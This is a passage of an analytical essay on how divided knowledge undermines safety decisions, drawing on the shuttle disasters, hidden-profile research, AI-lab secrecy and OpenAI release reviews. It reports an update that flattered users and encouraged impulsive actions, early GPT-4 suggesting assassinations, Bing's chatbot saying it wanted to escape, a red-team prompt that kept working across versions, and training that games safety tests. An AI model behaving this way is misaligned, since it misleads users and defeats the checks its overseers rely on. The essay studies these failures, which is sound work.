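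The two readings fit different levels of the hierarchy. Thiokol's managers had heard everything their engineers knew, so no partition explains their decision. Lund explained that Thiokol normally had to prove a booster was ready, but that night he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove it would fail, and they couldn't. Marshall's managers are a mixed case. They had heard the argument but not that the opposition in Utah continued, although Allan McDonald of Thiokol testified that he argued with Mulloy in person during the break. There was a real partition at Levels I and II. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts, and Marshall's director testified that he would have objected. Such testimony is easy to give after a disaster, but Hardy said during the call itself that he would not go against the contractor.

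Relevant evidence was also available in the flight records, but nobody at any level had put it together. On the call, the discussion of temperature focused largely on two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. Gas had leaked past a seal on both, which made temperature look unimportant. Investigators later sorted all the earlier flights by temperature, including those without damage, and found heat damage to O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Even a perfectly open meeting would have missed this pattern unless someone had thought to include the undamaged flights.

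### The same pattern in 2003

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that engineers asked for satellite images of the wing but managers refused, having concluded without adequate data that the damage could be repaired after landing.

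Vaughan found much of the *Challenger* pattern again in the *Columbia* accident. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and managers faulted them for requesting images outside the proper channels. Nobody had told safety staff about the *Challenger* teleconference. With *Columbia*, they attended the management meetings but raised no objections because they lacked authority and data of their own.

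NASA had classed damage to the heat-resistant tiles as a maintenance matter before the shuttle flew, so Columbia's foam problem had left no trail of worried memos like the one about Challenger's O-rings. Staff also had 16 days instead of one evening, and video of the strike circulated widely within the agency. More time and wider access to the raw evidence did not solve the problem, because the people with authority had already decided what a foam strike meant.

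Vaughan told the accident investigation board in April 2003 that she had seen no sign of schedule pressure directly affecting the decisions about *Columbia*. She reports in *System Effects* that the board later found evidence that it had. That evidence makes the case look somewhat less like pure structural secrecy. The board's agreement with her theory is not fully independent support for it, because the chairman had read her book within two weeks of the accident, and she later joined the staff and wrote a chapter of the report. The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding, a remedy discussed in a later section.

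NASA also stopped flights during these years to repair other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. So NASA caught some dangers and missed others under the same structure. Vaughan argues that the faults it missed were ambiguous and that the shuttle seemed to tolerate them. That is plausible, but two disasters at one agency can't show how often divided knowledge leads a group to make mistakes.

### Experiments with hidden profiles

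The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in a controlled experiment, published in 1985 as *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose between three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best on the full evidence. In one version, the experimenters gave every student all the evidence. In another, they gave all four students A's faults but split A's merits among them, and did the reverse for candidate B. This arrangement is called a hidden profile, because the group can see which candidate is best only if members share what each alone knows.

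| Candidate | All the evidence | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good points, 4 bad | 2 good points, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |

Any group could have reconstructed the first column by talking. When everyone had full information, 83% of groups chose A, compared with 24% with the hidden profile. Before discussion, 61% of these students had favoured B, and afterwards 71% of the groups chose B, so talking did not correct the error.

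Facts known to only one member of a group often go unmentioned, partly because fewer people can bring them up. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to one comes up 30%. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Even sharing every fact may not be enough. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from partial information often kept it after seeing everything, because they gave less weight to facts that contradicted it. A reviewer who hears a verdict before seeing the evidence may therefore read the evidence less fairly.

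### What the meta-analyses found

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more shared than unshared facts, with a gap of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had full information. Groups that mentioned more of the unshared facts tended to make better decisions. Whether members met in person or communicated by computer made no difference, so moving a review from a meeting to a chat channel would probably not help much by itself.

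*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), a meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch, covered a wider range of teams, drawing on 72 studies and 4,795 groups. The correlation between sharing information and performing well was about 0.42. It was about 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member had, and 0.32 for being generally open and talkative. Some of the correlation may arise because successful teams find it easier to talk. Teams also shared less when their members' knowledge overlapped less, which is when they would gain most from sharing.

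Teams shared more information when their discussions were structured, when members cooperated, and when the task had an answer they could show to be right. Stasser and two colleagues found in 1995 that groups brought up more unshared facts if everyone knew from the start who was the expert on what, and that telling each expert privately was not enough.

Disagreement helps too. In a 2006 experiment with 135 groups of three, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever reached the right answer. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member started with the right answer, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. A company could partly apply this by having reviewers write down their views before hearing anyone else's, although this only exposes disagreement that already exists.

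### Groups of language models

Yuxuan Li, Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado gave the same kind of task to groups of language models in a benchmark called HiddenBench, first released in 2025 and later expanded to 65 tasks. Across 15 models, groups with divided information chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single models with all the information, so an inability to solve the problem does not explain most of the failures. The groups quickly settled on what everybody already knew and rarely asked what others might not have mentioned. Larger groups did worse.

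This matters if a company has several AI agents review a model together, each with access to different records. Adding agents might make the review look more thorough while the evidence remains unshared. But the models in these tests are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking each other for evidence. The company could also easily avoid much of the problem by giving one agent all the records, unless security rules or the volume of material prevent it.

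### From student groups to companies

The experiments probably exaggerate how often groups in companies go wrong. Experimenters arrange the facts so that the shared ones point to the wrong answer, whereas in a company the shared evidence often points to the right one. The figure of eight times therefore applies to cases where the shared evidence misleads, and nobody knows how common those are in safety reviews. The students in the experiments also meet as strangers for less than an hour, often without access to their notes, while employees can search files, ask for another test and come back the next day.

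In other respects, the problem is harder for companies. Students in a hidden-profile study sit at the same table and read facts written in plain sentences. A safety reviewer may never meet the engineer who has the missing fact, might not understand the log that contains it, and may have less authority than the people who want to launch. At NASA, some of the relevant facts came up, but people with more authority dismissed them.

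The bias seems to carry over to professionals. In 1998, James Larson and colleagues showed three-person teams of physicians different versions of videotaped interviews with patients and asked them to agree on a diagnosis. The teams were more likely to discuss information all three had seen, and they raised it earlier. But the team leaders repeated unshared facts more and more as the discussion went on, which kept those facts in the discussion. The chair of a release review could do the same if someone first mentions the fact.

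## Deliberate limits on who may know

At NASA, people didn't get facts they needed, although hardly anyone was trying to hide them. AI developers also deliberately withhold some facts from their own employees, mostly for good reasons. Some of these restrictions don't hinder a safety reviewer, but others could leave her unaware that an important piece of evidence exists.

### What the companies are protecting

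A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it, and can then train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that copying several terabytes would take longer and be easier to notice. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company designed these controls to stop most criminals and corporate spies. The controls don't cover "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, which is a reason to keep the number of such people small. Strict control of the weights hardly hinders most reviewers, because they need to run a model and read about its behaviour, not copy it.

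Some training secrets are hard to guard because they fit into a one-line equation, which an employee could memorize and take to a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that the company tells people about each of its "compute multipliers", technical improvements that make training more efficient, only if they need to know. He thought that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knew every secret would be certain to have both a leaker and a spy. Under Anthropic's approach, which he compared to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, very few people could leak all the secrets, although more could leak one.

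Some findings are dangerous in themselves. In the same interview, Amodei described six months of work with experts on how biological attacks happen. Some of the knowledge an attack requires is scattered across textbooks or missing from them, and the team studied whether models could supply it. He declined to go into detail, presumably because a list of the missing steps would help an attacker even without the model. A newly discovered software flaw is similarly dangerous until somebody fixes it.

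Companies also restrict documents for legal reasons. An American court generally can't force a company to hand over confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, but the company can lose this protection by circulating them too widely. Lawyers may therefore ask staff to send a worrying finding only to them. The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so a company can keep a lawyer's memo private and still give reviewers the test results. It is unclear how often AI developers restrict safety findings in this way.

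### Restrictions at four developers

The best-documented restrictions are OpenAI's. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025, citing several people close to the company, that OpenAI limited information about a project to staff it had specifically admitted. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that this practice, called "tenting", applied to the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry during development, and that employees could discuss o1 with the people working on it only if they had access themselves. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The same person said that OpenAI later began giving people access to only what they needed. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting separated even senior staff from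 one another and slowed collaboration.

OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, though it says it was not responding to any specific incident. A hacker had already gotten into an online forum for OpenAI employees in 2023 and obtained internal secrets, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*, which cites a *New York Times* report. An open forum helps teams learn what other teams know, but it also exposes that information to anyone who breaks in.

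None of these accounts mentions safety staff. OpenAI published safety test results when it launched o1, so some safety staff must have had access to the project by then. If they joined only shortly before the launch, they would have missed most of what the model did during development, but the accounts don't give the date they joined.

The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. The compartments Amodei described cover training secrets, and he did not say whether reviewers have access to them. But when Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the full text to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and asked the reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. Amodei also speaks to all 2,500 staff twice a month about strategy and internal missteps, according to Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab,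 hard decisions are discussed openly*. Anthropic could be this open about its direction and still tightly control technical files.

Anthropic has also disclosed two gaps in the evidence available to its safety staff. As of February 2026, it did not monitor the use of Claude Gov, a version for national security customers who work on classified networks. Inside the company, an automated monitor checked a sample of activity in the coding tool Claude Code for more than 90% of employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they used the tool with customers' data and the monitor could not yet keep that data private. Confidentiality partly explains the second gap and presumably the first. Because Anthropic disclosed these gaps, anyone reviewing its risk assessment can allow for them.

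Google DeepMind has introduced a stricter internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some papers it considers strategically sensitive, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026). These rules keep findings from outsiders, including outside safety researchers, but they are not evidence that the company restricts information sharing between its own teams.

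Meta physically restricts access to its superintelligence organisation. In September 2025 its finance chief said that "a few dozen" people in a unit called TBD Lab were developing its next models (Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025)). Staff had to pass two layers of security with special badges to enter the wider superintelligence organisation, according to Huang's *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The group has its own building and works in isolation from other teams, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 Meta hired AI security specialists from the company Virtue AI. Two of them report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the superintelligence organisation, and a third new hire reports to the head of FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab (Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026)). These reporting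 lines don't show whether the specialists have access to TBD Lab's work.

The claim that secrecy shuts out safety reviewers at OpenAI and Meta is only an inference from how tight the restrictions are. The inference is reasonable for "everything or nothing" tenting, since a reviewer whose work touches many projects is unlikely to belong to all of them.

### The argument for need-to-know rules

The argument for narrow access assumes that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, that the company can foresee what its reviewers will need, and that reviewers can request anything they turn out to lack. If all three assumptions hold, the company loses nothing important by starting with narrow access.

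Each person who learns a secret adds to the risk of a leak, by an amount that depends on how many people already know. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is about 4.9% with 50 people and 63% with 1,000. Adding five reviewers to the 50 raises it to about 5.4%. The risk of a leak is therefore a strong reason to keep the secret from the rest of the company, but a weak reason to keep it from five reviewers. The risk is greater if a reviewer examines evidence from every team, because she then joins the very small group of people who could leak everything.

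The claim that the company can foresee reviewers' needs is much weaker. It holds for routine material, such as the scores that OpenAI's framework requires in a Capabilities Report. But a fact's importance often depends on other facts. For example, the log of a sandbox escape matters far more to a reviewer if another team has found that the model writes working attacks. To apply a strict need-to-know rule well, the person deciding whether the reviewer needs the log must know the other team's result, which the rule probably keeps from them.

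People asked to share restricted information have a personal reason to refuse. The 9/11 Commission found that officials in intelligence agencies risked criminal, civil and administrative penalties for disclosing information but faced no punishment for failing to share it. An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position, because she might lose her job over a leak but nobody is likely to notice if she doesn't share something.

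The reviewer can correct these mistakes through requests only if she knows what to request. She can ask for the remaining results of a test she has read about, but not for logs she has never heard of. Under tenting, colleagues who know about the logs may not be allowed to tell her. If she asks for "everything relevant", someone else has to judge what is relevant, and that person has the same problem as before.

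The 9/11 Commission proposed that agencies separate the content of each report from its sources and methods, and circulate the content as widely as possible. Anyone could then ask for more detail, and the system would record every request. The commission warned that the questions "may not come at all" unless analysts could easily find the clues that would prompt them.

An AI developer could do something similar with a register of restricted findings. Each entry would give the model, the type of danger, how serious it is and who has the details, but omit the working method. A reviewer could then see what she was missing and, if refused access, appeal to someone senior to the project's leaders. (Auditors may need wider access, which a later section discusses.) The register would still work only if someone recognised that a finding belonged in it. It would not have helped much with the shuttle's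 O-rings, for example, because the engineers had already classed the damage as acceptable.

### American intelligence before and after 2001

American intelligence agencies have tried both narrow and wide access, and each failed badly at least once. Before the 2001 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, different agencies held different facts about the hijackers. In January 2000 the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify one of them, Nawaf al Hazmi. Another agency could have obtained it by asking, but none did. In other cases, agencies distributed information only through restricted channels, or rules prevented them from answering a request. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* explains that the distribution of threat reports depended on their source and nature, and that agencies shared the highly classified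 ones with few people.

Restrictions explain only part of the failure. In late August 2001, a single section at FBI headquarters had both a memo from an agent in Phoenix about extremists at flight schools and the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whom agents had just arrested. Apparently nobody there connected the two. This looks more like the structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA than the effect of a need-to-know rule.

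Congress and two presidents then pushed the agencies towards wider sharing. The Congressional Research Service's June 2011 report, *Intelligence Information*, describes the main steps. The Patriot Act of 2001 and related laws removed most of the legal "wall" between intelligence and law enforcement. A 2004 law created a Director of National Intelligence, with authority to ensure the widest access consistent with security. In January 2009 a directive gave agencies a "responsibility to provide". By default, they had to let authorised staff use automated searches to discover everything the agencies collected.

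The results were uneven. Officials credit sharing with helping to stop a plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. But in November of that year an army major killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas, although the government knew he had been in contact with the subject of a terrorism investigation. The FBI had trouble linking his earlier messages to his later ones. On Christmas Day a passenger tried to blow up a plane approaching Detroit, after his father had warned American embassy staff that he might have become radicalised. Senate investigators found no intent to restrict the reports about him. Some didn't reach the right offices, and analysts had to search several databases and rely on memory to connect what they found. An AI company that opened all its logs to reviewers would have the same difficulty unless it also gave them time and good search tools.

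In 2010 the website WikiLeaks began publishing documents that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied from government networks. She had taken some 260,000 State Department cables and 90,000 intelligence reports. The cables were on a network with 400,000 to 500,000 users in the Defense Department. At a March 2011 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Senator Susan Collins complained that officials had failed to detect more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months, while her credit card company could spot an unusual purchase almost at once (*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012).

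The State Department responded by cutting that network off from its cable database, but it kept sending cables to more than 65 agencies. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House intelligence committee, blamed the policy of "need-to-share". *The Death of Secrecy* (2011), an article in the CIA's journal, argued that the system had swung from too closed to "unmanageably complex and dispersed". Collins and the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, warned against going back to hoarding information. They blamed the leak on missing controls, such as alerts for mass downloads and rules that match each person's access to their role.

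Collins and Lieberman were defending their own work, since they had written the 2004 law. But I think that they had the better argument.

Manning could copy huge numbers of cables unrelated to her job. Limits on bulk downloads would have stopped her without hiding any cable from the people who worked on its subject.

An AI developer has an easier choice than the government did, because it has only dozens or hundreds of safety reviewers. It can let them read test transcripts and monitoring logs on a system that blocks mass copying and records who opened what. These controls don't protect a secret short enough to memorise. The Congressional Research Service gives the identity of an agent as an example, and Amodei's one-line equations are another. The developer can protect such secrets only by limiting who knows them, but safety reviewers can usually do without them. The difficult cases are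 findings that are both short and necessary to the review, such as a simple trick for getting past a model's biological safeguards. The developer could have one or two expert reviewers examine the trick and tell the others how well it works.

### Partitions that improve a review

Some partitions make a review more reliable. Unlike with tenting, the people who lack the information know that it exists and why they can't see it.

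One example is keeping the questions and answers of a safety test from the people who train the model. If trainers know the questions, they can, perhaps unintentionally, teach the model to do well on them without making it safer. Amodei made a similar point about interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He said developers should never train a model to look good under such inspection, because the inspection would no longer be an independent check. He added that even looking at the results too often can interfere with the check, though much less.

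This can happen through selection alone. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a model, each of which responds dangerously to 5% of requests, and runs the same 100-question test on all of them. By luck, the best-scoring version will usually fail only one or two questions. If the team picks that version, it will report a failure rate of 1% or 2%, while a fresh set of questions would show 5% on average. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply to the trainers here, because what they learn changes what the test measures.

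Trainers need to know what went wrong to fix it. Evaluators can describe the type of failure without revealing the questions, but each round of feedback makes the test a little less independent, so they occasionally have to write new questions.

Another useful partition keeps reviewers from hearing each other's verdicts until they have written down their own. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. If two of them follow whoever speaks first, that figure falls back to 70%. The gain is smaller in practice, since reviewers who read the same report tend to make the same mistakes.

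This partition should end once the reviewers have recorded their first judgements. They then need to compare their evidence, because three verdicts contain much less information than the evidence behind them, as the example of the three warnings showed. The Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s, follows a similar sequence. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

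## Which test results reach the release decision

A test result may have no effect on a release even if everyone in the company is free to read it. The decision-makers may see only a one-word summary, or the result may concern an older version of the model. Executives may have fixed the launch date before the test began, or the review procedure may give that kind of result no weight. Many of the best-documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, put former executives and directors under oath. The number of OpenAI cases is therefore a poor guide to whether the company loses more evidence than its competitors.

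### What a pass leaves out

If testers ask a model 300 dangerous questions and it refuses every one, it might still answer as many as 1% of such questions, since a model with that failure rate would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time. After 3,000 straight refusals, that upper limit falls to 0.1%. Testers can truthfully report "no failures" in both cases, so a decider who sees only those words can't tell the strong result from the weak one. The "below threshold" reports in the three-team example had the same problem.

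A result also doesn't show how well the testers did their job. In 2022 about 30 people tested an early version of GPT-4 as OpenAI's red team. One of them, Nathan Labenz, recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that only half were engaged, most had little skill at writing prompts, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. He writes that they repeatedly underestimated the model, mostly because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. Anthropic found in its 2024 check that some of its own tests had the same flaw. Anyone who read such results without knowing the method could have thought the model weaker than it was.

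### Findings about an older version

Labenz spent two months testing GPT-4, working 80 hours a week by his account. OpenAI told the testers nothing about its plans except that they did not have the final version and that the launch would not come right away. The first version he used tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Near the end of the project, he got a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

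Some of these findings soon went out of date. Weeks after Labenz left the red team, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5, and he found its safety training far more effective than anything he had seen in his tests. But one of his prompts, which told the model to trick a target as a hacker would, kept working on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo came out in late 2023. GPT-4 Turbo refused the original wording but still complied with a subtler one.

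A company can find out which old findings still hold only by repeating the tests on the version it intends to ship. This takes little work if the testers kept their prompts, but it has to happen after the final version exists and before the launch, when time is shortest.

### GPT-4o and the launch date

Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, outside red teamers had worked with earlier snapshots for months, but the company's preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, had to wait for the finished model. The *Washington Post* reported that testers squeezed these evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees, to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Sources told Fortune (2024) that staff had nine days.

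Three people familiar with the matter told the *Post* that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party for GPT-4o before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, so the problem may have predated GPT-4o.

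OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future. A representative of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. His admission is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints because it came from the team that ran the tests.

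The party invitation proves little, because OpenAI could have cancelled the party. It matters more whether a bad test result could have changed the launch, and OpenAI had a plan for that case. In April, the representative discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team also held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

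This plan let OpenAI keep its date and still act on a clearly bad result, but it was much less useful for an unclear one. If a test had hinted that the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the testers would probably have wanted another week of experiments. The schedule had no room for them, so OpenAI would have had to treat the hint as either an alarm or a pass. The preparedness team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which received a scorecard of risks, that it would have limited time to analyse the results, so the group had less chance to ask about the evidence for a score.

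OpenAI's leaders knew that the testing would be rushed and went ahead anyway. None of these accounts describes a serious danger that a tester found but the leaders never heard about, and even the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. Nobody knew what a longer test would have found, so the main loss was evidence that the company never collected.

### The update that flattered users

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. On 24 and 25 April the company gave them an update of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

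OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Before a launch, the company ran automated tests of ability and personality, and safety tests that could block a release. Experts also talked to the model at length, which staff called "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one.

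The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these comments alone but decided to launch, which it now describes as "the wrong call".

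Whoever made the release decision had seen the testers' comments and discounted them. But nobody knew specifically that the model was flattering people, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. They might have known what the testers were sensing, although it is unclear whether anyone asked them.

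The way OpenAI builds updates made the problem harder to spot. Staff often test many small adjustments to training separately and then combine them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Suppose four changes each raise the share of flattering answers by three percentage points, and reviewers object only to a rise of five or more. Each change passes, but if the effects add up, the combined model's share rises by 12 points. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but those tests could detect only the problems they were designed to measure.

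The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had just started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal, and its A/B tests draw on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to please raters will therefore probably do well in those tests.

As an invented example, suppose the testers' unease raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to 25%, as one warning did for danger in the three-team example, and that users like 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones. If the two signals are otherwise independent, a good A/B result raises the probability further, to 33%, whereas OpenAI took its result as a reason to go ahead.

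OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the A/B results looked good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. Some updates would go first to volunteers, and the company would publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

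These changes address the right weakness, because the old procedure had no clear way to take a tester's unease into account. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly. Whoever makes a future release decision could still weigh a vague complaint against good numbers and reach the same conclusion. It would help if testers had to write down what felt wrong and try to reproduce it, since decision-makers would find a short list of odd replies harder to dismiss than a feeling.

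### What OpenAI's former board heard

A board depends on executives for nearly everything it knows about a model. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Several of the disputes behind the dismissal concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body that reviewed models for OpenAI and its main partner, Microsoft. Microsoft writes that the two companies set up the safety board's processes in 2021 to review models before their first release or later deployment, and used those processes for GPT-4.

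In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this body had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account of Keach Hagey's book about him. In 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

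A false report does more damage than a missing one. In the formal model, what a person knows is always compatible with the true state, so someone who lacks a fact knows the question is open. A director who hears, falsely, that reviewers approved all three changes thinks the question is settled and has no reason to ask for the paperwork.

In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that some employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He also said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first, according to the NZ Herald, which carried the story. Microsoft denied this at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

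Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian outlet that summarised a 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that GPT-4 ran in India before the safety board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't think the test itself posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent. Kokotajlo's second-hand account was therefore right that the model was GPT-4, and Campbell's sworn testimony supports his claim that the test ran without the board's approval.

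OpenAI's directors did not know this when they met. Madhyamam reports that Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. What Altman knew is less clear. The same summary says that OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. If Altman had not yet heard about the test, that would explain why he didn't mention it at the meeting.

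A third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as its general counsel. Someone who knows a colleague can easily check a claim about him by asking him, but a part-time director often can't. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that Murati also said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. People can detect this only by comparing what they heard.

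Accounts differ on whether the safety board ever reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That standard is sensible, but Schizer's answer doesn't show that the assumption was true.

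The directors' information was weaker than it may have seemed to them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo matter and didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Murati may well have been right about all of it, but a director who treated the memo and her own complaints as two separate warnings would have counted the same source twice.

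Labenz, a red teamer on GPT-4, writes that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI whether it had set any conditions for releasing the model, and staff wouldn't say. He then took his concerns to a director, who had seen a demonstration of the model but never used it. She was confident she could get access if she wanted to. Another red teamer told OpenAI about the conversation, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to outsiders. According to Labenz, staff told the director that she shouldn't trust him, and she replied that she would pursue the matter inside the company.

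OpenAI had some reason to object, since Labenz had also discussed the model with friends in AI safety research. But removing him closed a direct route from a tester to the board and left the director dependent on the staff whose work he had criticised. The director shares the blame, because she knew that the model existed and that she could try it, yet the board hadn't used that access.

Toner repeated under oath that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The Daily Journal quoted her as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things." ChatGPT ran on a model weaker than GPT-4, so her example is stronger evidence that the board heard little about products in general than that it missed a danger. McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what the chief executive told them.

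These witnesses have reasons to give this account. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and have had to defend that decision, and Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that Musk lost the case, but the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the result doesn't settle who told the board what.

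Still, four former insiders have described the same kind of problem under oath, and Microsoft's confirmation supports part of the story about India. The claim that the board lacked important facts is well supported, but the evidence that Altman deliberately withheld them rests much more on the witnesses' judgement of his motives.

### Microsoft's warnings about Bing

Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape its search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) found that users in India appeared to have seen similar behaviour months earlier. According to Semafor, Microsoft at first didn't disclose that it had tested the chatbot there or what it might have learned from the feedback.

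OpenAI, which built the model, had also advised Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because its answers could be inaccurate and unpredictable, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*. If that report is right, the executives who decided on the launch had the general warning and went ahead anyway. It is unclear whether they had also seen the Indian users' complaints. A general warning is easy to accept and then set aside, but a transcript of the chatbot behaving strangely with a real user might have been harder to ignore.

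## Who knew what in two incidents of 2026

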